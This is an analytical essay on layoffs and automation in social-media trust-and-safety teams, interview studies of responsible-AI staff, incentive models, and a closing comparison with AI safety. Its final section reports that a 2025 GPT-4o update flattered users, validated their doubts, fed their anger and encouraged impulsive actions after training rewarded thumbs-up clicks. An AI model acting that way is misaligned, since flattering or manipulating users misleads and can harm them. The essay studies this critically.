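In January 2025 Meta decided to allow some attacks on immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously banned, and to move moderation teams from California to Texas. It would focus its automated systems on severe violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and mostly rely on user reports for less serious ones. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that this shift in enforcement might be the most important change. A hateful post may never reach a reviewer if everyone in the group where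 it appears agrees with it.

That spring Meta also began automating its product risk reviews. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that product teams would have more say over risks in 90% of cases, to "simplify decision-making". Insiders quoted in Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) thought this description played down the problems that removing people could cause. According to Fortune (2025), the software would take over employees' work of assessing dangers to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. This affected Meta's integrity work more directly than a layoff of moderators would, because such reviews take place before a product reaches users.

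TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in February 2025 and again in July 2026. A spokesperson told The Straits Times that the company was concentrating parts of this workforce in a few hubs (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026).

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would hand much more moderation to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to report someone to the police. The company then laid off a tenth of its workforce. By November, one employee had described moderation at Meta as the work of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

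### Comparison with company-wide layoffs

If layoffs hit safety staff no harder than other employees, safety teams should have lost roughly the same proportion of staff as the whole company. The figures allow only a partial check. Those for Twitter come from *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The figure of 20 TikTok jobs comes from AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026), and Meta's total in 2026 comes from The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

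| Company and date | Safety staff lost | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2022 | The Responsible Innovation team (about 24 people), most of them due to move to other jobs | No figure for that month |
| Twitter, after October 2022 | 30% of trust and safety staff; 80% of trust and safety engineers | About 50% in the first round |
| YouTube, early 2023 | All but one person on misinformation policy, by one source's account | 12,000 jobs at its parent, Alphabet |
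| TikTok, February 2025 | At least 12 people in Singapore | No total |
| Meta, spring to November 2026 | Half or two-thirds of some moderation teams, by one employee's account | 10%, or about 8,000 jobs |
| TikTok, July 2026 | About 20 people in Singapore and an unknown share of 300 in Dublin | No total |

Twitter cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, a smaller share than it cut from the company overall, though most news coverage gave a different impression. It kept most of the people who handle complaints but lost most of the engineers who build safety tools. It also cut the moderators it employed directly by 52%, so the 30% figure probably includes contractors, who kept their jobs more often. Twitter told the regulator that, as of May 2023, it had run no tests to reduce the risk of its recommendation systems amplifying hateful conduct. It also had no tool designed to detect "pile-ons",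 in which many accounts abuse one person at once. It may not have had such tests or such a tool before the sale either.

Small teams that studied products or wrote policy seem to have suffered the deepest cuts. That impression comes partly from news coverage, since reporters are more likely to hear about a team that was eliminated than one that lost 5% of its members. The "skeleton teams" at Meta were likewise one employee's worst examples, and they can't show what happened to the average team in a moderation staff of thousands.

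### A downturn, or something longer

The most reassuring explanation of the cuts is that technology companies hired too many people in good years, cut staff when revenue fell, and will hire again. This fits the first wave well. Meta's revenue was falling when it closed its Responsible Innovation team, and YouTube's cuts were part of a much larger reduction at Alphabet.

Financial pressure explains the later cuts much less well. By 2026 Meta was spending billions of dollars a year on AI, so it could have afforded moderators. There is also little sign that the jobs lost in 2022 have returned. Meta's next big decision about product risk reviews was to automate them.

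Politics explains some of the changes that the downturn doesn't. In 2023 the newsletter Platformer asked whether the industry had passed "peak trust and safety", and suggested that the peak had come between Donald Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. In *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), Platformer considered it obvious that the peak had passed. It blamed a long pressure campaign by American conservatives, including hearings led by Representative Jim Jordan, and the example Musk had set at X. Political pressure explains Meta's new speech rules better than its layoffs. The pressure is also somewhat cyclical, because the companies had built up these teams after the political scandals of 2016, and another scandal could make them hire again.

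Automation differs from other causes of staffing cuts because it removes the job itself, so moderators who lose their jobs to it won't get them back when advertising picks up. In 2025, language models took over about half of the review requests that Meta would have sent to people, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected this to save the company billions a year, though Meta says its aim is better quality.

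Teams that lost staff to AI might regain them if the software disappoints. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had achieved less than it expected. TikTok has not attributed its 2026 cuts to AI, although its statement about them mentioned "the latest technological innovations".

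New laws have meanwhile created jobs. One in five new trust and safety roles in 2025 was in policy and compliance, according to job-listing data cited in Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media*, and many of these involved overseeing AI. Companies often filled them with compliance professionals rather than people with trust and safety experience. The data don't show whether the profession grew or shrank overall. But workers at a 2025 industry conference told Platformer that their jobs had changed little, and that laws had forced employers to pay attention to child safety. They were busy with age checks and systems to detect adults grooming children.

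The downturn explains the timing of the first cuts but not why they continued. The decline has been uneven. A company can add staff for age checks and audits while going without people who study what content its ranking system spreads, and total headcount would not show the shift.

### Hate speech and response times on X

The regulator's figures for X come closest to measuring the cuts' effects directly. After the sale, X's median time to respond to user reports rose by 20% for tweets and by 75% for direct messages, where user reports were its only way of finding hateful messages. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was not a neutral party, as she later took X to court over a separate notice, but the figures came from X itself, which was legally required to answer her questions.

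A smaller staff would be expected to respond more slowly, but slower responses could also result from more reports, and by most accounts there was more to report. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for posts containing slurs from a list, then used software to discard those that didn't seem hostile. Of 100 remaining posts that they read, 91 were clearly harmful.

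The researchers estimate that hate posts rose from 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. Ordinary posts rose by only 8%, so the ratio of hate posts to ordinary posts rose by about 38%. Transphobic slurs more than tripled. The estimates are based on a sample of about 3,000 hate posts, which is small for a period of 17 months, but the increase was still 44% when the researchers left out the week with the biggest spike.

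Likes on hate posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more such posts to like. This casts doubt on Musk's claim in December 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech, although likes are only a rough guide to how often posts were seen. The paper is inconsistent about the rise in likes on ordinary posts, giving it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its own weekly averages imply 32%. All three figures are lower than the rise for hate posts.

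The increase started shortly before Musk took over, while the old safety staff still worked there. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected looser moderation because he had promised it. They also mention the US midterm elections and the return of well-known accounts that Twitter had suspended for promoting hate as possible factors. They say they can't attribute the rise to any particular policy or to the smaller safety team.

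The old team did not have hate speech under control either. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a complete record of one day on Twitter, September 21, 2022, about five weeks before the sale. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, and about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later.

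The hateful tweets that had been removed were not obviously the worst ones. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate, and tweets that drew more attention were, if anything, less likely to be removed. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be removed than neutral tweets, after adjusting for other differences, so the company could enforce a rule when it made that rule a priority. The five months extend into Musk's ownership, but the old team had about a month to act before he took over, and excluding accounts he later reinstated did not change the estimates.

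### Separating staffing from everything else

At least five things changed at X within a few months. Roughly:

change in hate posts online = fewer removals + looser rules + returning accounts + changes in what other users post + outside events

Because X both cut staff and reinstated banned users, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed. The regulator found that X had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts by May 2023, apparently in Australia alone, and had not monitored them more closely than other accounts. Of these, 194 had been banned for hateful conduct. Inman Grant plausibly called the combination of returning users and fewer staff a "perfect storm".

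The old team's record puts a rough limit on the first term. If the team had removed 20 of every 100 hateful tweets and X then stopped removing any, 100 would have stayed online where 80 did before, an increase of 25%. Hickey and colleagues estimated an increase twice as large. The comparison is loose because the two studies define hate differently and cover different languages, but it suggests that much of the rise came from people posting more hate. Even a better-staffed team would have had trouble removing enough posts to offset that. Staffing could still matter indirectly, because suspending an account prevents all of its future posts and some users behave better when they think somebody is watching.

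The cuts can also have delayed effects. A classifier keeps running after the engineers who built it leave, but it gradually gets worse as people invent new slurs. A study that ends about seven months after the layoffs began would miss most of that decline.

A better comparison would be between regions, because X cut a larger share of its trust and safety staff in some than in others. It lost 45% in the Asia-Pacific region and 30% worldwide. Musk's purchase affected every region at once, so if response times slowed most where X had cut most, fewer staff would be the likely reason. X could check this quickly with its own records.

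### Meta's 2025 changes

The public evidence on Meta's policy change comes mostly from Meta. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day, so even the lower estimate means hundreds of thousands of daily mistakes. By March 2026, Meta was describing the results of its changes as positive.

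Meta's content removals fell sharply between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

Correcting mistakes probably explains only part of the drop. If 10% to 20% of the 7.4 million hate speech removals in early 2024 were wrong, avoiding all of those mistakes would have cut removals by 0.7 to 1.5 million, but removals fell by 4 million. The error rate for hate speech may have been higher than average, but it would have had to be 54% to account for the whole drop. The rest must come from less searching, less hateful content, or narrower rules that no longer count some posts as violations. Meta's removal counts don't show how much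 each contributed.

In a proper evaluation, outsiders would apply the same rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change. They would count both the harmful posts that Meta missed and the harmless ones it removed.

### The argument that trust and safety overreached

Supporters of the cuts think the old system itself did a good deal of harm. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs in late 2024, admitted before the policy change that "our error rates are too high" and that the company punished too many people unfairly, The National News Desk reported. Joel Kaplan, who succeeded him, blamed "mission creep" and argued in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress.

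Complaints about excessive moderation do not come only from conservatives. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission about automated mistakes and pointed out that some of them had censored LGBTQ+ content. The free-speech group FIRE argues that strict moderation can produce some of the extremism it was meant to prevent. By its account, many people who think a large platform treats their side unfairly will move to a smaller one where everyone agrees with them, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

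Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, also accused governments and "legacy media" of pushing for more and more censorship. Critics thought he was trying to please the incoming Trump administration. An essay in Tech Policy Press accepts that politics influenced the decision but argues that it also matches Zuckerberg's earlier statements. Zuckerberg pointed to a speech he gave at Georgetown University five years earlier.

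The complaint about mistakes is strong, given how many innocent posts Facebook's own hate speech classifier flagged. However, EFF objected that Meta had applied its new standard selectively, loosening the rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech in particular. If Meta relaxed its rules to win favor with one government, it has not escaped government pressure.

The audit of Twitter also suggests that a platform can delete many harmless posts and still leave most hateful ones online, so excessive removal is only part of the problem. Removing fewer posts would spare more harmless ones but leave more hateful ones up. To reduce both errors, a platform has to judge individual posts better, which may take more reviewers. Meta promised in January 2025 to add staff to handle appeals.

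The censorship argument for the cuts is mostly about deleting posts, which was never the integrity teams' main job. Facebook's researchers had wanted to change the reshare boost partly because doing so didn't require anyone to decide which opinions were acceptable. Someone who opposed censorship could have fired half the moderators and still kept those researchers and the Responsible Innovation team.

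### Whether software can do it better

Meta also argues that AI now moderates better than people. In its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In earlier tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had noticed. They also work in far more languages than the 80 or so that Meta covered before, and they can't be harmed by processing violent images all day, as many moderators have been.

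In January 2025 Kaplan blamed automated systems for "too many mistakes", and Meta has since turned to more automation to fix the problem. This may be consistent, because the older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang, and large language models handle both better.

Meta employees complained in 2026 that the models still removed harmless posts and often misunderstood languages other than English, and that users had more trouble reaching a person who could correct an error. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* notes that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If Meta keeps few such reviewers, it will have less new material to train them on. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta from 2020 to 2022, told NPR that some automation could help with product risk reviews, but that their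 quality would suffer if the company pushed it too far.

Tonneau and colleagues tested automated moderation on their Twitter sample. No model found most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. The models included GPT-5.1, which newer models have since surpassed and which the researchers prompted without examples, so the result doesn't refute Meta's claims about its systems in 2026. The models were much better at ranking tweets for human review. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that a model scored as most suspicious, so a small number of people could read those first.

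They simulated this arrangement with reviewers paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. With as many moderators as X reported in 2023, it would prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or $66 million on its 2021 sales, which a company could easily pay. Doing the same in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, which would be a serious expense. Arabic would be especially expensive, requiring at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results.

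Meta's claim is also hardest to judge for individual languages, because a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average could make far fewer in English and more in Amharic. Meta could answer much of its employees' criticism by publishing the error rates of people and software in each language.

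## Interviews and incentive models

A company with capable staff and good intentions can still regularly overrule its risk researchers. The leaked memos and court records mostly concern a few disputes at one company, while interview studies cover more companies and describe routine work that doesn't make the news. Economic models of incentives help explain why staff under very different leaders report similar problems.

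### Who took part

Most of the interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which deals with problems such as bias in a company's models. Like integrity staff, they examined their own employer's products. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the people a company makes responsible for ethics across its departments. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) looked at what helped or hindered this work. Rumman Chowdhury, one of its co-authors, took over Twitter's ethics team soon afterwards. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined how companies carried out their stated principles. For *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Lindsay Blackwell, formerly of Facebook and Twitter, held workshops with people who moderate content or who build or study moderation systems.

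| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at large companies with offices in California | Interviews, plus fieldwork in the industry |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people from 19 organizations | Interviews in late 2019, then a conference workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff | Interviews, plus about 40 hours of observation in 2022 |
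| Blackwell | 33 people from technology companies, universities and nonprofits | Six workshops in mid-2022 |

The interview studies rely on small groups of volunteers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements. Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees to recommend others. Blackwell first approached only people she already knew, because taking part could put their jobs at risk. Referrals and personal contacts reach people who wouldn't answer a stranger's email, but frustrated employees may well recommend others who are also frustrated.

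The studies also include few of the managers who did the overruling and can't show how often it happened. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so cases where researchers won are the hardest to find. Academics seldom study these workplaces. Knittel and Menking (2024), in *Bridging Theory & Practice*, reviewed 75 works on online harassment and cyberbullying and found that almost all the data came from users and public material.

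### Responsibility without authority

Ali and colleagues heard that engineers and product managers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff couldn't require a review, pay for better data or order a change before launch, so they had to persuade people. One man, called Dave in the study, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another person in the field avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

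Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. They often consulted the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model. By then, adopting a suggestion that could have shaped an early design meant a delay, and the product team would reply that it had no time.

Some managers never consulted their company's fairness or responsible AI team. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the business for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are weak evidence, but the five managers who hadn't heard of such a team couldn't have been knowingly overriding one.

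Sociologists call this gap between a company's stated policy and its daily practice "decoupling". Critics often suspect "ethics washing", a deliberate show of concern. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working on generative AI, points out that the gap can also start with employees, when their mandates are unclear and their performance reviews leave out ethics. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Some didn't know how to mention it in a performance review.

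Most organizations in that study acted only under outside pressure. Staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organization ProPublica found out about a problem. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute described something similar at Facebook in a conversation published in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025). Employees would warn about an issue for a year, then use bad press to get the company to act. A reform that looks like a panicked reaction to a scandal may therefore be based on old internal research.

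At the workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups proposed a veto over AI systems for people ranging from ordinary employees to board members. No one could overrule it for other business reasons. This would solve the problem of authority, but people with the veto might block too much, because they would be blamed for any harm they let through but not for useful products they blocked.

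### The risks of objecting

Employees who object also risk their careers, because promotions depend on launches and metrics. One of Ali's interviewees called it risky to be "very loud" about slowing a product down. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day with nothing to protect him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organizations by October 2020, but the study doesn't report why.

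Reorganizations cause damage that is harder to see, even when managers don't intend it. Ethics staff who rely on personal relationships lose them when teams move. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Technology companies reorganize often because they believe it keeps them flexible.

Allen says that when Facebook reorganized Civic Integrity, it told about half the team that it had no more integrity jobs for them. His account is second-hand, because he left Facebook in 2019, before the reorganization. If he is right, Rosen left out a serious loss of expertise when he assured people that the work continued in a larger team.

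### Having to prove that safety pays

Interviewees in all four studies complained about metrics. Most of those in Rakova's study said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. The ethics owners in the study by Metcalf and colleagues repeatedly discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews.

The intern with three bosses had worked at a company that depended on engagement, where he measured the benefits of slowing down parts of the product. He had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it, which in effect meant predicting a future scandal and estimating its cost. He never saw evidence strong enough to show that.

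One of Blackwell's participants, a data scientist at Google who had worked at Facebook, described another bias. People see a platform's moderation mistakes at once, but the damage from failing to moderate appears later and is harder to count. Managers can therefore defend inaction more easily than moderation, even if they care about both kinds of error.

Staff can also exaggerate the conflict. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, told Blackwell that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement." But when Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users' activity didn't change. Dave often met engineers who feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but he didn't find that it did. Some overrides may therefore have been meant to prevent losses that nobody had verified.

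### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two jobs but can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays a large bonus for the measured job, the worker, who has limited time and energy, will do more of it and neglect the other. The employer may end up worse off than with no bonus. In a talk summarized by MIT Sloan, Holmström gave the example of teachers, who may spend too little time on creativity if their pay depends mainly on test scores.

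In a simple version of the model, which ignores the risk to workers when results depend partly on luck, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is:

best bonus = value of the measured hour − k × value of an unmeasured hour

Here *k* is the number of hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured job for each extra hour on the measured one. Suppose an hour spent raising engagement is worth $100 to a company, an hour spent looking for harm is worth $80, and each extra hour on engagement takes half an hour from the search for harm. The best bonus is then $60. If the search for harm were worth $200 an hour, the best bonus would be zero, and the company should pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

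In Blackwell's workshops, Jan Smole, who had managed trust-and-safety processes at TikTok, gave an example close to the textbook case, saying that moderators under heavy pressure to work fast cut corners, which led to mistakes. Disabato said Facebook's performance reviews rewarded flashy launches over slow, essential work such as dealing with the firms that employ moderators.

VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives two remedies. The employer can avoid strong bonuses or split the jobs between different people. Technology companies have mostly split the jobs, by setting up integrity and ethics teams with their own goals. This works well if one person's success doesn't depend on the other's. But an integrity team and an engagement team work on the same feed, so a fix by one can lower the other's results. The two teams then argue at the launch review over the same conflict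 that a single employee would have faced in deciding how to spend the day.

Dave had once heard that a safety metric among the company's main goals "would have just changed everything." Such a metric would probably help, but only with harms the company can count. Another of Blackwell's participants, the researcher Joseph Seering, observed that a company can more easily report how many posts it took down than how many problems it prevented. If the company rewards takedowns, its safety staff will have less reason to work on prevention.

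The model assumes that the employer wants both jobs done. It explains well why a product manager might neglect a risk that the chief executive would have wanted fixed. It is less useful for decisions that Zuckerberg made himself, because he set the goals that everyone else had to meet. Whether a chief executive refuses a fix depends more on what the whole company stands to gain or lose.

### An invented launch review

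All the figures in this example are invented. A platform earns $10 billion a year from its feed, where people see harmful posts 20 billion times a year. The integrity team has tested a ranking change that cuts harmful views by 10% and engagement by 0.5%. If revenue falls in line with engagement, the change prevents 2 billion harmful views and costs the company $50 million a year. The change is worth making if preventing one harmful view is worth more than 2.5 cents.

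Suppose the average harmful view does 4 cents' worth of damage, so the change prevents $80 million of harm. The company bears some of that harm itself, through fines and through users and advertisers who leave. The rest falls on users and on people who may never have opened the app. The company's yearly result is:

net gain = share of the harm the company bears × $80 million − $50 million

| Share of harm the company bears | Harm it avoids for itself | Net gain from launching |
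|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | −$42 million |
| 25% | $20 million | −$30 million |
| 62.5% | $50 million | $0 |
| 100% | $80 million | +$30 million |

A company that bears a quarter of the harm loses $30 million by launching a safety measure, although society as a whole gains $30 million. Its executives could therefore refuse to launch it even if they believed all the researchers' figures.

They might also doubt the numbers. A large test could put the lost revenue between, say, $40 million and $60 million. If each view does between half a cent and 10 cents of damage, the change would prevent between $10 million and $200 million of harm. Even executives who counted all the harm as their own might honestly disagree about whether to launch.

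If the product manager at the review has a bonus that depends on raising engagement by 1% this quarter, the change wipes out half of her target. She then has a reason to oppose it even if the company as a whole would gain, which is another example of the multitask problem.

A refusal can also be right. Suppose the team finds more changes, each of which removes 10% of the remaining harmful views and 0.5% of the remaining engagement. The sixth change would prevent only about 1.2 billion views but lose nearly as much revenue as the first. That is 4.1 cents per view prevented, slightly more than preventing the harm is worth. Executives who cared about everyone equally would launch the first five changes and refuse the sixth, and the researchers who proposed the sixth might conclude that the company cared only about growth.

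The opposite mistake is to accept a little more risk each time. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed sensible risk procedures but gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. NASA at least had a clear list of outcomes it would not tolerate, such as loss of life. Metcalf and colleagues argue that technology companies have no such formal limit.

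### When safety pays for itself

The launch review assumed that the company gets back only part of what it gives up. Supporters of the business case think that safety protects a platform's users, advertisers and reputation, so a good change should eventually raise revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry*, written by practitioners, claims that most platforms understand that safety can increase engagement and loyalty in the long run. A person interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues was more cautious: "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money."

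The hypothetical change could fit this view. Suppose the cleaner feed keeps some users and advertisers who would otherwise have left, which adds 0.3% of revenue in the second year, 0.6% in the third, and so on. The company loses $50 million in the first year and $20 million in the second, then gains $10 million, $40 million and $70 million. By the end of the fifth year it is $50 million ahead. A month-long A/B test would show only the initial loss, and a manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to wait for the later gains.

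The business case should hold when the company needs the money or attention of the people who suffer or notice the harm, and those people can easily leave. eBay's buyers could stop bidding if sellers cheated them. Danielle Citron, a law professor who has advised platforms since about 2009, told Jackson that advertisers had a similar effect on social media in 2014. That year abusers threatened women in the gaming industry and spread stolen nude photos of celebrities. Advertisers objected to appearing next to rape threats, and platforms put far more money into moderation. Citron had been making the moral argument for years and would like to think it had persuaded the platforms, but she gives most of the credit to the market.

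The model predicts that the business case will fail when the victims aren't the customers. Citron found Google the hardest company to persuade to act on intimate images posted without consent. The person searching for such an image may be satisfied with the result, and the victim has no business with Google to take elsewhere. Citron campaigns on this issue and was describing her own negotiations, but her account fits the prediction. The business case is also weak when harm builds up too slowly for people to notice its source, or when they stay on a platform because their friends are there.

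The answer can also differ between platforms. The rankings tested by Stray and colleagues increased use of X but reduced use of Facebook and Reddit. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company is at a disadvantage if it follows rules its rivals ignore. If users or advertisers move to a less careful rival, a change that would pay off for the whole industry can still lose money for the first company to adopt it.

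### From judgment to compliance

Laws can address both problems because they apply to every competitor and can make companies bear more of the harm. In the hypothetical launch review, fines that raised the company's share of the harm from 25% to more than 62.5% would make the change profitable. Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics more seriously, though some worried that the rules might be too crude to fit every platform. In a survey of the Integrity Institute's members, 84% wanted more regulation of social media.

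Citron and Waldman worry about how companies carry out such laws. They argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance rather than collapsing, as work that once involved policy staff, designers and engineers becomes paperwork for a single department. Waldman explained the process to Jackson using the work of the late sociologist Lauren Edelman. A company's lawyers interpret a law and write a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a plan, and an engineer turns the plan into code. Each of them understands the job differently, so a duty to reduce harm may end up as a duty to file a report about it.

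Citron and Waldman also argue that budget cuts alone don't explain the decline of safety teams. Waldman points out that a company can let its staff set up any number of teams without giving any of them a route to power. It can also divide a team's funding among four departments, so the team has to beg four managers for money. This matches the interview studies' findings about authority. But money matters too. By Citron's account, a research team at Facebook found that users stopped misbehaving when someone explained what they had done wrong, and executives replied that this was too expensive.

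Citron knows these companies unusually well from advising them, and Waldman from field research on how they apply the law. But they didn't survey a defined sample, so it is hard to tell how far the change has gone. *Trust and Safety Work* (Shulruff 2024), which draws on 112 job postings and six interviews, also lists "formalization" among the trends in the field, though work can become more formal without involving less judgment.

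In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) objects that the harms of 2025 came from companies that didn't seem to care about the consequences, rather than from too much attention to procedure. He also thinks Citron and Waldman say too little about politics. He is right about Meta's decision that year to loosen its hate speech rules, which no compliance department required. But Citron and Waldman's warning applies when a company has a legal duty and looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. That temptation can be strong. Meta's lawyers advised researchers to limit their studies to reduce the company's liability.

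Many of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed would have welcomed more procedure. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every new product's development and a committee's approval for sensitive products. They mostly liked this system. Filling in the assessment form changed little by itself, but it brought in experts while a team could still change its design. This process gives safety staff some of the authority they lack, provided the people who read the form can stop a launch.

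Citron and Waldman also suggest a union for trust-and-safety workers. It could strengthen their position and might negotiate the kind of protection Dave lacked. Jackson likes the idea but doubts it will succeed soon in the United States, where the Trump administration has weakened the agency that protects union organizing.

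## AI safety teams compared

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there as a researcher, working on how to build and price AI models and on early safety policies. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she warned that OpenAI was making the mistakes Facebook had made.

Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later stopped holding the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that Facebook had made private information public through changes it presented as giving users more control. Hitzig blames this on an advertising business that rewarded engagement. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thinks ads that draw on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.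 She doesn't consider ads unethical, and she expected OpenAI's first ones to follow its rules, but she worries that depending on ad revenue will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules."

OpenAI had addressed this worry when it announced the test. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*). It also promised to separate ads clearly from the chatbot's answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described a future like the one Hitzig fears as a dystopia (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). These promises cover what OpenAI does now. They don't settle Hitzig's prediction about what it would do once it depended on ad revenue, because the company can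 revise them on its own.

When a subscriber pays a flat fee, OpenAI gains little from longer conversations beyond keeping that person subscribed, because every question uses more computing power. With ads, longer conversations bring in money. The comparison with Facebook therefore fits the free version of ChatGPT better than the tools AI companies sell to businesses.

### What integrity veterans recognize

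Many people who worked on social media safety also see the similarity to AI safety. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues that integrity workers have faced many of the obstacles to safe AI for years. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, calls the belief that more use always means more value the "original sin of social media." On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), he warned that the same belief would lead AI companies to build chatbots that flatter people and pretend to be their friends.

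Others stress the differences. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on her time in TikTok's safety teams to point out that social media mostly amplified what users wrote, while AI systems write and act themselves. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety staff explains in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* why some of the old tools no longer work. Social media teams could spot a harmful campaign by how fast people reshared it, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no reshares. The writer now works for a company that evaluates AI models, so has an interest in finding AI companies' own checks insufficient.

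David Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, told Iyer and the podcast's host that AI companies have at least three kinds of safety staff. Some study catastrophic risks, some study bias and accountability, and some handle abuse by users. He thinks these groups rarely talk to each other. Facebook's record may be a good guide to how a company treats staff who worry about flattery, but not those who worry about bioweapons.

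### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn it for all free users by the next day.

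The fault lay in how OpenAI scored answers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The April update gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks a part in the score. Simplified:

score = main rating + w × share of users who click thumbs-up

Suppose an honest answer has a main rating of 8 and pleases 60% of users, while a flattering one has a rating of 6 and pleases 90%. If *w* is 5, the honest answer scores higher, 11 to 10.5. If *w* is 10, the flattering one scores higher, 15 to 14. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did conclude that the new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem with MSI, which gave a five-word insult 30 times the weight of a like.

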